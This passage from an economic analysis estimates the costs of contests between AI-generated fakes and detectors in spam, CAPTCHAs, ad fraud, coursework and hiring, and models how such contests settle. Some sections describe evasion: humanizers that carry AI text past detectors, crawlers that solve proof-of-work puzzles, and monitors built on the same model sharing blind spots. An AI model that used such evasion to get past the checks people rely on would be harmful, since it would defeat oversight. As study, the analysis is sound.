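The estimate also gives a rough test of the contest formula. Suppose the job is worth $10,000 more to an applicant than their next-best option. With 291 equal rivals, the lottery version of the formula predicts that applicants will together spend almost all of the $10,000. In the estimate, they spend about $1,500 in total, including the person who gets the job. That fits an exponent r of about 0.15, which means extra effort hardly improves anyone's odds. This is plausible when employers interview only about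 one applicant in 25. Adding the employer's $1,095 gives a dissipation ratio of about 0.26.

These averages can't be used to estimate a national total. Greenhouse's smallest customers receive 474 applications per hire and its largest receive 171, and many employers in shops, restaurants and construction hire without software like Greenhouse's. In *For every 10 jobs, there are 2,539 applicants* (Royle, 2026), Greenhouse's chief executive says that most applicants apply to the same famous companies.

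The estimate can reasonably be applied to Greenhouse's own data. Reading 161.8 million applications at two minutes each costs its American customers about $270 million over eight months. Writing them at 10 minutes each costs applicants about $670 million. AI accounts for only part of each amount, since people would have applied for these jobs anyway.

### What wrongly rejected applicants lose

In the Greenhouse survey, 90% of employers believed they had turned away real candidates whose applications looked fake or AI-generated, and 34% said they often did. Employers can rarely confirm this, because they seldom learn who sent an application they rejected without speaking to the applicant. Their belief is plausible, though, since detection software disagreed with about a third of the staff's suspicions in the study of university admissions essays.

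*81% Of Job Seekers Rejected Without Human Contact* (Michelle, 2026) reports that 81% of American job seekers have been rejected without speaking to an interviewer. This is weak evidence of what AI-written applications cost applicants, because even in 2021 employers interviewed only 7% to 8% of applicants.

A wrongful rejection costs an applicant more the better their chances were. If the job is worth $10,000 more than their next-best option, an average applicant with a 1 in 291 chance of getting it loses about $34. A strong applicant who would have reached an interview loses about $1,000, because about one in ten interviewees for business jobs gets an offer. As with wrongly rejected websites, society loses only the difference in value between the rejected applicant and whoever gets the job instead.

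Wrongful rejections do more harm when they fall repeatedly on the same people. Suppose employers wrongly discard a tenth of honest applications. If the mistakes fall evenly, each applicant's chances stay about the same, because their rivals lose applications too. If they all fall on a fifth of applicants, such as people whose English strikes readers as artificial, that group loses half its applications and needs twice as many to get the same number of interviews. If a job search normally takes ten weeks and a week without work costs $800, the ten extra weeks cost each of them $8,000.

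As a remedy, Greenhouse proposes letting every applicant speak to an AI interviewer for about 15 minutes. Of the employers already using AI interviews, 40% said they had found strong candidates they would otherwise have missed. In the UK and Ireland, 57% of job seekers who had taken a live AI interview said it helped them show their skills.

But 291 interviews of 15 minutes take almost 73 hours of applicants' time, worth about $1,800 per hire. The employer doesn't pay for this time, which is worth more than the employer's entire cost in the estimate. If nothing else changed, the interviews would have to lead to a hire worth $18,000 more at least one time in ten to make up for it. Applicants can also use AI during the interview. In Greenhouse's earlier American survey, 65% of hiring managers had caught applicants using AI deceptively, for example by reading answers from an AI-written script.

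## What do the costs add up to?

The cost estimates for the five contests use different years, currencies and hourly values for people's time. For example, the CAPTCHA study used $7.50 an hour and the spam estimate used $25. A sum of the unadjusted figures would partly reflect those choices.

### Putting the contests in one table

The table gives yearly costs in billions of late-2026 dollars. American consumer prices are about 45% higher than in 2012 and 70% higher than in 2005, so Rao and Reiley's $6.5 billion for spam filtering becomes $9.4 billion, and the 2005 figure of $1.31 billion becomes $2.2 billion. The costs include unpaid time at $25 an hour and paid staff time at the staff's pay.

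Scaling national figures up to the world is riskier. Anderson and colleagues treated the UK as 5% of the world economy, which multiplies anything unusual about Britain by twenty, and they urged "utmost caution" with the results. For coursework, the number of students is a better guide than GDP. The low end of the coursework estimate applies the British rate of recorded AI cases to the 71 million students at institutions that use Turnitin. The high end assumes each of those students submits one essay a year under full enforcement.

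The advertising row assumes $400 billion of online ad spending a year. Juniper Research's figures imply about $380 billion for 2023, and *Dazed & Confused* cites $491 billion for 2021. The low estimate puts fraud at 0.2% of that spending, and the high estimate puts it at 1%. The high estimate in the CAPTCHA row combines Cloudflare's count of checks with the 7.2 seconds that paid volunteers needed. The hiring row covers a year of applications to Greenhouse's American customers, assuming each takes 1 to 30 minutes to write and 2 to 7 minutes to read.

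| Contest | Year and place | Generators | Detectors | Bystanders | Transfer left out | Kind of source | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 2010–12 volumes, world | Up to 0.3 | 2.2–9.4 | 1.5–13.7 | 2.8 (payment fraud by email, US reports) | Infiltrated botnets, market research | Medium for generators, low for the rest |
| CAPTCHAs | 2010–23, world | Under 0.1 | | 0.3–8.4 | | Timed users, assumed volumes | Low |
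| Advertising fraud | 2023–26, world | 0.4–2.0 | 0.6–2.4 | Up to 1.2 | 0.8–4.0 | Matched ad records, company accounts, court cases | Medium for theft, low for the rest |
| Coursework | 2023–26, Turnitin's customers | Under 0.1 | 0.1–2.5 | Up to 0.4 | Under 0.1 | Contracts, timed hearings | Low |
| Job applications | 2026, one vendor's US customers | 0.1–3.0 | 0.4–1.4 | | | Application counts, assumed times | Low |
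| First four rows | | 0.4–2.5 | 2.9–14.3 | 1.8–23.7 | | | |

A blank cell means there is no usable figure. The sum excludes job applications because that row covers only one vendor's customers in one country, and most of the time it counts is ordinary job hunting. The coursework row omits the learning that students skip and the career delays caused by false accusations, either of which could exceed everything the row includes.

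The first four rows add up to between $5 billion and $41 billion a year. The low end comes from setting every input low and the high end from setting every input high, so the true total probably lies well inside the range. Of the inputs in the table, the value of time affects the total most. Valuing time at $7.50 an hour instead of $25 lowers the range to between $4 billion and $25 billion.

Two inputs rejected for the table would matter even more. If fraud took 20% of ad spending, fraudsters would burn about $40 billion instead of at most $2 billion. If every CAPTCHA took 32 seconds, as Cloudflare estimated, honest users would lose another $29 billion. Together these inputs would raise the upper end to $107 billion, so the range depends heavily on which sources are credible.

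### How a few answers make a loss estimate

Most headline figures for online crime come from surveys that ask people what they lost. Florêncio and Herley (2016), in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys*, explain why such surveys can produce badly wrong estimates even with a representative sample.

If a survey asks 1,000 people about their losses and scales the answers up to a population of 200 million, each dollar reported adds $200,000 to the estimate. One person who claims to have lost $50,000 therefore adds $10 billion. If that claim is exaggerated, no other answer can cancel it out, because a loss can't be less than zero. Errors therefore push the estimate up much more easily than down.

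Surveys about sex show the same effect, and unlike crime surveys, they can be checked for consistency. In two groups of the same size, men's total number of female partners must equal women's total number of male partners, but men report three to nine times as many. Most of the gap comes from a few men who claim very large numbers.

The problem is worse when victims are rare. If 2% of people are victims, a survey of 1,000 people includes about 20. If their losses are as unequal as American wealth, about half the estimate comes from one person. Florêncio and Herley therefore recommend comparing the average loss with the median, the loss of the person in the middle. In one set of complaints to the FBI, the average was $5,580 and the median was $575. They would discard any survey that doesn't report both figures or another measure of concentration.

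The US Federal Trade Commission's survey estimate of identity theft losses fell from $47 billion in 2004 to $15.6 billion in 2006, then rose to $54 billion in 2008. In 2006 the commission excluded two people's answers that would have added $37.3 billion. Including them would have raised that year's estimate to about $53 billion, so their exclusion could account for the entire dip.

No figure in the table is extrapolated from a survey of losses, but one could easily be added. Suppose someone asked 1,000 students how many hours they had lost to accusations of AI use, then scaled the answers to Turnitin's 71 million students. One student who claimed 500 hours would add nearly $900 million, twice the table's maximum for all honest students. The payment fraud figure in the transfer column is less sensitive to false reports. The FBI adds up complaints without scaling them, so an invented loss adds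 only its own amount. The larger error there probably comes from victims who never report.

Percentages are safer than dollar totals because each person counts once, but they still mislead when the event is rare. If 1% of people suffer something and another 1% habitually make things up, half of the reported cases could be false.

### Sources that sell the cure

Companies that sell defences publish many of the other figures. Ross Anderson, the Cambridge security engineer who led the 2012 study of cybercrime costs, described many private-sector reports as "basically marketing brochures" in MIT Technology Review's *No One Knows How Much Cybercrime Really Costs* (2016). The British government had commissioned his study after one such report, by a subsidiary of the defence company BAE, met with disbelief for putting the cost of cybercrime to the UK at £27 billion a year. That total included £21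 billion in losses to companies, much of it from stolen trade secrets, and Anderson and colleagues found no obvious foundation for those claims.

These contests give a way to measure the bias. White Ops, which sells protection against bots, estimated Methbot's daily revenue at 46 to 93 times what the operators' records showed for one day. Cloudflare's figure for the time per CAPTCHA was about nine times the Irvine average. These comparisons don't justify a standard discount, because researchers tend to check the most striking claims.

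Some sources have the opposite incentive, to undercount. Ad platforms earn fees on fake views, and a university that does less to look for cheating records less of it. Clayton also points out that researchers get much of their data from companies under confidentiality agreements, so other researchers can't reproduce the results. Even a victim's first estimate of its own losses can be wrong. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC put its losses from one malware outbreak at $255 million, then cut the figure to $84 million.

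### Do market totals cap the estimate?

Spending on security should be an upper limit on some of the costs in the table. Gartner (2025) put worldwide spending on information security at $193 billion in 2024 and forecast $240 billion for 2026. Statistics Canada's *Impact of cybercrime on Canadian businesses, 2023* (2024), a survey of 12,462 enterprises, found that businesses spent C$11.0 billion on preventing and detecting cyber incidents in 2023.

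Canada produces about 2% of the world's output, so scaling up Statistics Canada's figure gives a world total of roughly US$400 billion, twice Gartner's. Part of the gap is because Statistics Canada counts the salaries of companies' own security staff, which were the largest item at C$3.8 billion. Rich countries like Canada also spend more on security relative to their economies.

Both ceilings are far too high to narrow the range. They also cover few of the costs in the table, since security budgets don't include recruiters' reading time, misconduct hearings or bystanders' losses.

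The size of the email security market gives a tighter upper limit on what organisations pay for spam filtering. Fortune Business Insights' *Email Security Market Size, Share & Industry Analysis* (2025) valued the market at $5.2 billion in 2025, while *Email Security Market Size, Share, and Outlook, 2025 Report* (2025) put it at $7.6 billion. Their forecasts for 2032 are further apart, at $10.7 billion and $29 billion. Neither 2025 figure is audited, but both fall within the table's range of $2.2 billion to $9.4 billion. They exclude the filtering that Google and Microsoft do for free email accounts.

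### Counting shared costs once

Email security products usually stop phishing and malware as well as spam. The advertising row counts only a third of the verification companies' costs as spending on fraud. If a third of email security spending also went to stopping bulk spam, that would come to $1.7 billion to $2.5 billion, close to the low end of the spam row.

Infected computers cause a larger overlap. Criminals use the same kind of hijacked machine to send spam, load fake ads and steal bank passwords. Anderson and colleagues therefore listed the cost of dealing with these machines separately, at about $25 billion a year worldwide for antivirus software, patching, clean-up, companies' general defences and policing. Adding that amount to both the spam and the advertising rows would count it twice. The table leaves it out, so its total is too low by whatever part spam and ad fraud cause.

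CAPTCHAs protect email sign-ups from spammers and other accounts from fraudsters. The time people spend on them is counted only in the CAPTCHA row. Moving part of it to the spam row could show the full cost of spam without changing the total. But ending spam would save less time than the part moved, because websites would keep their CAPTCHAs to stop people from trying stolen passwords.

Anderson and colleagues published no total because they feared people would quote it without the caveats. Their figures for the newer online crimes in the UK add up to about $170 million. The estimates ranged from precise counts to rough guesses, and a single rough guess could outweigh all the careful figures. Here too, the assumed number and length of CAPTCHA checks can outweigh everything measured about advertising.

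### The part due to AI

Most of these costs existed before ChatGPT. Nobody can observe what they would be today without AI, so estimates usually use an earlier year as the baseline, and the result depends on the choice of year and trend.

In the Canadian survey, spending on prevention rose from C$9.7 billion in 2021 to C$11.0 billion in 2023, an increase of only about 2% after adjusting for the roughly 11% rise in Canadian prices. Spending on recovery from incidents doubled, from C$0.6 billion to C$1.2 billion. But recovery spending had already grown by about half between 2019 and 2021. If that trend had continued, it would have reached C$0.9 billion by 2023 anyway, leaving C$0.3 billion to be explained by AI and all other new causes. The survey covers only the first full year after ChatGPT's release, so it provides little evidence about the effect of later models.

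This method gives a rough bound when applied to the table. Nearly all of the cost in the coursework row is due to AI, because universities bought the detection software and opened the cases in response to it. Spam filtering seems to cost no more in real terms than it did in 2012, although the sources for the two dates differ. The CAPTCHA row assumes the same number of checks before and after 2022, so it can't show any effect of AI. No before-and-after figures exist for advertising fraud, so AI could account for anywhere from none to all of that row.

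On those assumptions, AI accounts for between $0.1 billion and $8.5 billion a year, or 2% to 21% of the total. The top of that range is too high because it includes all advertising fraud as a cost of AI, even though schemes such as Methbot and 3ve were running before 2019. The range leaves out new precautions, such as phoning suppliers to confirm bank details, which could cost a couple of billion dollars a year.

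AI can also lower a bill. In the estimate for one business job, quicker writing offset most of the rise in the employer's cost.

### Who pays, and how much of the prize is gone

Bystanders bear between 35% and 59% of the total across the four rows. They bear nearly the whole cost of CAPTCHAs and, at the high end, more than half the cost of spam. Universities bear most of the measured cost of policing coursework. In hiring, applicants probably bear more of the cost than employers.

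Detectors outspend generators most heavily in spam, by at least 7 to 1 and perhaps more than 30 to 1. *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* found a similar imbalance across the newer computer crimes, which cost the typical citizen tens of cents a year, while defences cost tens of dollars. For older crimes, losses exceed spending on protection. Anderson and colleagues cite a Canadian estimate for 2003 in which crime cost victims $47 billion, while people and businesses spent $10 billion protecting themselves.

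Spending is more balanced in advertising, where detection costs between one third and six times what fraudsters spend. The pattern reverses in hiring, where writing the applications for one business job is estimated to cost about 2.5 times as much as reading them.

The dissipation ratio is below one wherever the data allow an estimate, except possibly in advertising. For spam it is between 0.1 and 0.4, taking the prize as what spammers would earn if every message got through. For one typical business job it is about 0.26. In advertising, the two sides together spend 0.65 to 3.5 times what fraudsters steal. The prize also includes the theft that filters prevent, so if filters stop half of all attempted theft, the ratio is 0.3 to 1.8. Coursework has no ratio because nobody has priced what a university loses when it awards a degree for skills the graduate lacks. For CAPTCHAs, generators spend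 very little relative to the prize and the websites' spending is unknown. Honest visitors also lose up to $8.4 billion worth of time, which the ratio doesn't count.

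## When do these contests settle, and when does the waste keep growing?

The cost totals for the five contests are snapshots, so they don't show whether the waste will grow. A contest settles when neither side can gain by changing only its own spending, and that spending can still be high. Email providers, for example, could keep spending billions of dollars a year on filters because cutting back would cost them more.

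Spending can also grow for years without either side gaining an advantage. In an even Tullock contest, for example, doubling both prizes doubles what each side spends, but half the fakes still succeed. A stable success rate therefore doesn't prove that a contest has settled, and spending can be high without the contest getting worse.

### When attacks wear down defences

Unlike the Tullock formula, Bono's model lets an attacker's AI weaken the defender's. The generator is a hacker and the detector is a company. The hacker buys *a* units of AI and the company buys *d* units. An attack succeeds with probability

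q = q₀h / [q₀h + (1 − q₀)(1 + δds)]

Here q₀ is the success rate before either side uses AI, and s measures how much of the hacker's activity the company's systems can pick up. The factor h starts at 1 and rises as the hacker buys more AI. The factor δ is the protection from each unit of the company's AI. It falls as the hacker buys more AI, because the hacker gets better at evading the defences.

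Suppose q₀ is 20%, s is 1, and the company has 4 units of AI with δ at 1. If the hacker has no AI, attacks succeed 4.8% of the time. The hacker then buys enough AI to double h and cut δ to a quarter:

q = 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.8 × 2) = 20%

Attacks now succeed as often as they did before either side bought AI, but both sides are paying for the AI. The company's purchases also gave the hacker a reason to buy more, because tools for evading defences are worth more against a company with many defences.

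Bono shows that the contest has at most one equilibrium in which both sides buy AI if two conditions hold. First, each extra unit of AI the hacker buys must raise h by less than the one before. Second, δ, the effectiveness of each unit of the company's AI, must fall no faster than δ₀/(1 + βa), where a is the amount of AI the hacker has bought and β sets how quickly it weakens the company's. If β is 1, the company needs 2 units after the hacker's first purchase to match what one unit did before it, 3 after the second and 4 after the third. If it needed 2, 4 and then 8, the hacker's returns could rise with spending. The contest could then have several equilibria, and which one it reached would depend on where it started.

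In the proof, the hacker anticipates the company's reaction, so the game differs slightly from one in which both choose at once. When δ equals δ₀/(1 + βa), the result holds in both games. The result does not cover outcomes in which one side buys no AI. Bono also proves that if there is only one equilibrium, the two sides reach it from any starting point, as long as they adjust gradually.

The cost of that equilibrium depends on β. The table assumes prizes of 100, unit costs of 1, q₀ = 20% and h = √(1 + a).

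| β | Hacker's spending | Company's spending | Total | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 7% |
| 0.1 | 9 | 9 | 18 | 12% |
| 1 | 18 | 6 | 24 | 45% |

In Bono's simulations, how the contest settles depends on β. When β is small, AI attacks soon become unprofitable and the contest settles quickly in the company's favour. At middle values, the hacker spends more as defences grow, then less once the odds get too poor. The contest settles more slowly and may overshoot. When β is large, both sides keep spending heavily and the contest settles into a costly steady state.

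Nobody has measured β in any of the five contests. It seems to be high for detection software, since one cheap humanizer got nearly all AI text past Pangram.

### Learning from other targets

A company has to protect many places at once, such as email, laptops and customer accounts. Bono assumes that it has a fixed capacity for following up warnings, which it divides among N places. A share γ of what it learns at one place also helps at the others. The effect of the hacker's first unit of AI, divided by the effect of the company's first unit, is

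R = αN / [δ₀s(1 + γ(N − 1))]

where α is the increase in h from the hacker's first unit. Above 1, R favours the hacker. The table assumes that R is 0.5 when there is one place to defend.

| Places to defend | Nothing shared (γ = 0) | A tenth shared (γ = 0.1) | Everything shared (γ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 5 | 2.6 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 50 | 4.6 | 0.5 |

With 100 places and no sharing, the hacker's first unit has 50 times the effect of the company's. Sharing a tenth of the information removes most of that advantage. These results depend on capacity being fixed. If automated systems can follow up warnings everywhere at little extra cost, adding places doesn't help the hacker, even without sharing.

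Email filters work better than checks on job applications, perhaps partly because an email provider can see the same message arrive in millions of inboxes, while an employer sees only the applications it receives.

Bono also claims that companies across an industry may spend too much on their own defences, because part of the benefit comes from diverting hackers to someone else. They may also share too few warnings, because most of the benefit goes to other companies. Both arguments follow standard economic reasoning, but Bono does not derive them from a model with many companies.

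Bono proves that good sharing can deter complex attacks, but the proof assumes that these attacks make money when sharing is poor and lose money when it is good. Hackers with a lot to gain may switch to simpler attacks instead.

Sharing information is different from buying the same software. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), a theoretical study of AI cyberattacks on finance, shows that monitors built on the same AI model have the same blind spots. If the correlation between their errors is 0.3, averaging ten monitors cuts the error variance to 37% of a single monitor's, and averaging a thousand only to 30%. Universities that all use the same detection software therefore gain little from each other's checks, and a humanizer that beats the software at one university beats it at all of them.

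### What keeps the total growing

Prizes and costs are fixed in Bono's model, so the contest can settle. If they keep changing, the total waste can keep growing.

A fixed prize limits spending. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* proves this even for contests that could last forever, in which a side wins only by getting several rounds ahead. When the prize grows, spending in the lottery version of the Tullock formula grows in proportion. Spending can also grow faster than the prize. In one model in *Success functions in large contests* (2024), where each extra unit of effort costs more than the last, doubling the prize quadruples spending.

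When a contest becomes easier to enter, more rivals join. Their combined spending stays within the value of the prize, but nothing limits the work of reading their submissions.

When AI lowers the weaker side's costs, spending rises as that side catches up and falls once it pulls ahead. *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests* (2026) finds that spending peaks in a similar way when each rival's effort can weaken the other's. Past the peak, doubling the power to weaken a rival's effort halves expected spending, but rivals then choose their effort at random, so any one round is hard to predict. Growth in spending caused by one side's falling costs therefore ends without reform, though sometimes because the detector has lost.

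AI that narrows the gap between able and less able applicants also raises waste, but applicants will not spend more than the reward is worth.

In the earlier example of an even contest, honest people's losses from checks double each time both sides' unit costs halve. After four halvings, they lose 160, more than three times the 50 that the two sides spend together. Neither side bears these losses, so neither has a reason to stop.

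**The cost of keeping up.** Detection software has to improve as generators do. Suppose keeping up costs $1 million a year now, and the buyer discounts future costs at 5% a year, meaning that a cost of $1.05 next year counts the same as $1 today. The formula in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* then gives

Value today of all future spending = $1 million / (5% − yearly growth in the cost)

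The total is $20 million if the cost stays flat, $50 million if it grows by 3% a year, and $100 million if it grows by 4%. At 5% or more, no finite budget is enough.

The formula assumes a constant price per check. If AI cuts that price as fast as the number of checks grows, the yearly bill stays flat. In advertising, the number of checks has recently grown faster than the price has fallen. DoubleVerify's figures for the third quarter of 2026 imply about 11% more checks at a price only 2% lower. These figures cover one quarter at one company, and some of the growth may come from new customers.

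*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* also describes a race that may never settle. The attacker's capability grows unless the defender removes opportunities to use it, and greater capability opens new opportunities. The model has one balance point, which is unstable, so the starting positions determine whether the defender drives the attacker's capability down or never catches up. But neither side in the model reconsiders its spending, so it may exaggerate how much a race would escalate.

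### How well can anyone detect AI text?

Spending on detection makes more sense if detection can keep working. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) gives the best-known limit on detection. The limit depends on the total variation distance (TV) between AI and human text, which is 0 if the two are statistically identical and 1 if they never overlap. The share of AI text a detector catches can exceed the share of human text it wrongly flags by at most TV.

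A common measure of accuracy is AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random AI text a higher AI score than a random human text. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The limit is

AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

| TV | Best possible AUROC | Most AI text a detector can catch at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 11% |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 51% |
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 91% |

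Sadasivan and colleagues argue that detection will get harder because better models write more like people. Their evidence is thin, since it comes from artificial data and from GPT-2, released in 2019. Later detectors have done well on unedited AI text. In Karr and colleagues' test, Pangram caught nearly all the new AI-written abstracts and flagged none of the human ones from 2013–15, so the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text for that material must be close to 1.

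Pangram and GPTZero missed nearly all of the abstracts that the humanizer had rewritten, but this doesn't show that TV had fallen close to 0, because a better detector might still find differences. Karr and colleagues also didn't check whether the rewritten abstracts kept their scientific meaning.

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, reply that a detector can do much better with more text from the same source. Suppose TV is 0.2 and a test flags 60% of AI posts and 40% of human ones. The test is right 60% of the time on a single post, about 85% of the time when it uses the majority result from 25 posts, and about 98% with 101 posts. If TV falls to 0.1, it needs about four times as many posts for the same accuracy.

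Collecting more text works best for social media accounts that post every day. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) points out that a teacher can't collect extra samples of one student's essay. A longer essay helps only partly, because its sentences are not independent samples. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, notes that extra text never makes the best possible detector worse, but that errors don't necessarily fall to zero. Mixed writing slows the improvement further. A formula in *Advancing Machine-Generated Text Detection from an Easy to Hard Supervision Perspective* (2025) implies that if half of the AI text is human-like, a detector needs four times as much text.

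Students also differ from one another. Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, points out that a university usually doesn't know how a particular student writes. If some students write much as AI does, any detector that catches AI essays will also flag theirs:

Average false positive rate ≥ share of such students × (share of AI text caught − TV)

If a tenth of students write within a total variation (TV) distance of 0.05 of AI text and the detector catches 80% of AI essays, it wrongly flags at least 7.5% of honest essays. As Garland says, these numbers are illustrative because nobody has measured how much student writing overlaps with AI text.

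The inequality also suggests that ordinary AI text overlaps little with student writing. A detector that catches 80% of AI text and wrongly flags at most 1% of student work is possible only if fewer than 1.4% of students write that much like AI. GPTZero wrongly flagged almost no admissions essays written before ChatGPT, which also suggests a small overlap. Humanizers could increase the overlap by making AI text resemble the way many students write. A detector retrained to catch that text would then have to accuse more of those students.

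*DACTYL* (2025) argues for continuing the contest, citing social media companies that have been fighting bots since 2010. Pangram finds texts that confuse its detector and retrains on them, and it beat the other ready-made detectors on *DACTYL*'s test by a wide margin. Retraining may well keep such products useful, but the seller has to keep paying for it, and it can't remove errors caused by real overlap between human and AI writing.

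### When the detector gives up

A detector who expects to lose may stop spending. In the lottery example, the company stopped checking once it faced 100 units of faking. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* reaches a similar result for a defender who divides a fixed budget between detecting attacks and preventing them. Once attackers are capable enough, the defender does best to spend nothing on detection. In one example with such attackers, total risk is 1.50 if the whole budget goes to prevention and 2.65 if half goes to detection. The result assumes that detection pushes attackers towards harms it can't catch, so it doesn't apply to every contest.

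Some universities are already giving up detection software. Luckhurst (2026) reports in *More U.K. Universities End Turnitin Contracts* that Westminster and Newcastle will drop Turnitin in 2027, after a similar decision by Southampton. Westminster's reasons fit the theory best. It called Turnitin's plagiarism checker "largely ineffective against the most significant current integrity risk", meaning generative AI, and said the AI detector risked false positives. Newcastle and Southampton cited worries about how Turnitin might use student data, though Turnitin says it does not train generative AI on student work. Mashabane (2026) reports in *SA universities move beyond AI detection tools* that some South African universities have stopped using AI detectors because of doubts about their accuracy.

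Dropping detection software saves its price and the staff time spent on its flags, but students can still hand in AI work. Goldbach (2026), in *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper*, describes research published in November 2026 by England's higher education regulator and Advance HE, a charity that works with universities. The research, which drew on the views of 244 staff and 91 students, found that students can use AI to complete many unsupervised assessments to a high standard, sometimes in minutes, while showing little of what they know. Goldbach once built plagiarism checkers and now argues against AI detectors, but these findings come from the regulator's research.

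Other universities have made their penalties harsher. According to *Does It Appear Less AI-Generated?* (2026), students whose theses score above 20% on detection software can lose their degrees. The paper cites false positive rates of 5% to 12% for widely used tools, which would mean 500 to 1,200 false flags per 10,000 honest theses. Commercial detectors scored a Chinese literary preface from the year 675 as more than half AI-generated. Honest students who could lose a degree to a false flag have much more reason to pay for a humanizer, so harsher penalties can increase spending even if no more students cheat.

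### Where the five contests stand

| Contest | State in late 2026 | Main evidence | What would test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk spam | Probably settled at a high cost | Filtering seems to cost no more in real terms than in 2012 | Spam per inbox and filtering cost per user, every year |
| CAPTCHAs | Settled for generators, but uncertain for honest users | Most solutions still cost well under a cent, but new puzzles take about 31 seconds | Google's records of checks per day and seconds per check |
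| Advertising fraud | Spending on checks still growing, trend in theft unclear | DoubleVerify sold about 11% more checks | Matched ad records that include small advertisers, every year |
| Coursework | Not settled | Some universities are dropping the software while others raise penalties | Cases and staff hours per 1,000 students, alongside supervised tests of what students know |
| Job applications | Grew until early 2026, may have levelled off | Applications per hire rose from 121 to 291 over five years at Ashby's customers | Applications and interview hours per hire while hiring is steady |

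The evidence on spam comes from comparing figures from different sources, and we can infer little from it about targeted fraud, where cheaper research on victims may still be adding to the waste.

The waste from CAPTCHAs could grow or shrink, depending on whether websites choose background scoring or the new, slower puzzles. A website can switch between the two in a day, so the total could change quickly.

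Hiring is the hardest contest to judge because the job market changes the figures as much as AI does. Applications to Greenhouse's customers stayed flat between January and August 2026 while hiring rose. AI may have stopped driving up applications, or better job prospects may have offset its effect by leading people to apply less often. Eight months of data from one company can't separate these two explanations.

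## What reduces the waste?

A contest that has settled at a high cost stays there until the prizes, the costs or the number of fakes a generator can send changes. The table applies each remedy to the same even contest as before, with prizes of 100, unit costs of 1, and 0.4 worth of honest people's time lost for every check. Each remedy is strong enough to cut the share of fakes that succeed from 50% to 20%.

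| Remedy | Generator's resources | Detector's resources | Honest people's time on checks | Total burned | Extra cost of one honest item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 25 | 10 | 60 | 0 |
| Checks cost a quarter as much | 16 | 16 | 25.6 | 57.6 | 0 |
| Each item requires 3 worth of computing | 16 | 16 | 6.4 | 38.4 | 3, burned |
| Each item requires a fee of 3 | 4 | 16 | 6.4 | 26.4 | 3, paid to someone else |
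| Generator's prize falls to 25 | 4 | 16 | 6.4 | 26.4 | 0 |
| Generator can send only 4 items | 4 | 16 | 6.4 | 26.4 | 0 below the cap |

Cheaper checking, for example through shared warnings, saves almost nothing here because the detector checks more and honest people lose more time. Requiring senders to do computing wastes 12 more than charging a fee because nobody receives what the generator spends on it. Honest senders' computing adds to this waste, and once they send more than seven items, the total is higher than with no remedy.

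The savings also depend on the starting point, and a remedy can reduce theft while increasing waste. If fakes cost only a quarter as much as checks, quadrupling the cost of fakes cuts their success rate from 80% to 50% but raises the two sides' combined spending from 32 to 50, because checking becomes worthwhile again.

### Charging in computing time

*Pricing via processing or combatting junk mail* (Dwork and Naor, 1992) proposed that a sender's computer should solve a moderately hard puzzle before reaching an inbox. In the best-known version, called hashcash, the computer runs the recipient's address, the time and a trial number through a scrambling function, trying new numbers until the result starts with enough zeros. This takes many attempts, but the recipient can check the answer with one.

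Twelve years later, in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, Laurie and Clayton calculated how hard the puzzle would have to be. A spammer's computer cost about $1 a day to run. If the spammer charged 0.005 cents per message, the computer had to send 20,000 messages a day to break even, and a 4.3-second puzzle would have prevented that. But spammers had once charged 0.1 cents, and sellers who made a $33 profit per sale could still afford that price. At 0.1 cents, each computer needed to send only 2,000 messages a day to cover its running cost and the spammer's pay, so the puzzle had to take 43 seconds.

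Spammers would buy fast machines, and even the best puzzles took four times as long on the slowest computers. A puzzle that limited spammers to 2,000 emails a day would therefore limit honest senders with the slowest computers to about 500. That is about 8 times the 60 or so ordinary emails an average computer sent each day, compared with 33 times for a limit of 2,000.

Spammers could also use hijacked computers to solve the puzzles. If they had a million, keeping spam to 1% of all email would require a puzzle that takes 346 seconds, which leaves honest senders a margin of about a factor of 4. Someone who sends 100 emails a day would need almost ten hours of computing each day. Laurie and Clayton concluded from the records of a large British internet provider that many honest senders would have to send less.

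Their figures also allow an estimate of the waste. If a computer used 120 watts while solving puzzles, electricity for the world's roughly 15 billion ordinary emails a day would have cost $670 million a year at 43 seconds per email and $5.4 billion at 346 seconds. The higher amount is close to Rao and Reiley's $6.5 billion for all spam filtering. CircleID reports that Dwork later agreed that hijacked machines had made the idea unusable for email. CircleID also describes a variant that tracks each computer's reputation, on the grounds that a machine that suddenly starts sending email is more than 95% likely to be sending spam. That variant spares established senders but burdens honest newcomers.

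Proof-of-work returned in 2025 to protect websites from programs that copy pages for AI companies. Anubis, a free tool by the programmer Xe Iaso, makes a visitor's browser solve a small puzzle before it loads a page. In August 2025 the security researcher Tavis Ormandy calculated that one cheap server could solve the puzzles of all 11,500 or so sites using Anubis in about six minutes, or 0.03 seconds per site. If server time costs 4 cents an hour, each site's puzzle costs 0.00003 cents to solve. A visitor who waits two seconds on an old phone loses 1.4 cents' worth of time at $25 an hour. Anubis did stop crude crawlers that could not run its code, which saved site owners money on servers. But that same month Codeberg, which hosts free software projects, reported that crawlers could now solve the puzzles. Once they can, Anubis mostly shifts costs from the site to its human visitors.

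### Refundable deposits

A deposit charges only senders whose messages turn out to be unwelcome. *An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communication* (Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash, 2006) proposes an "attention bond," a deposit that an unknown sender must put down to deliver a first message. Each recipient sets the amount and can keep the money or return it.

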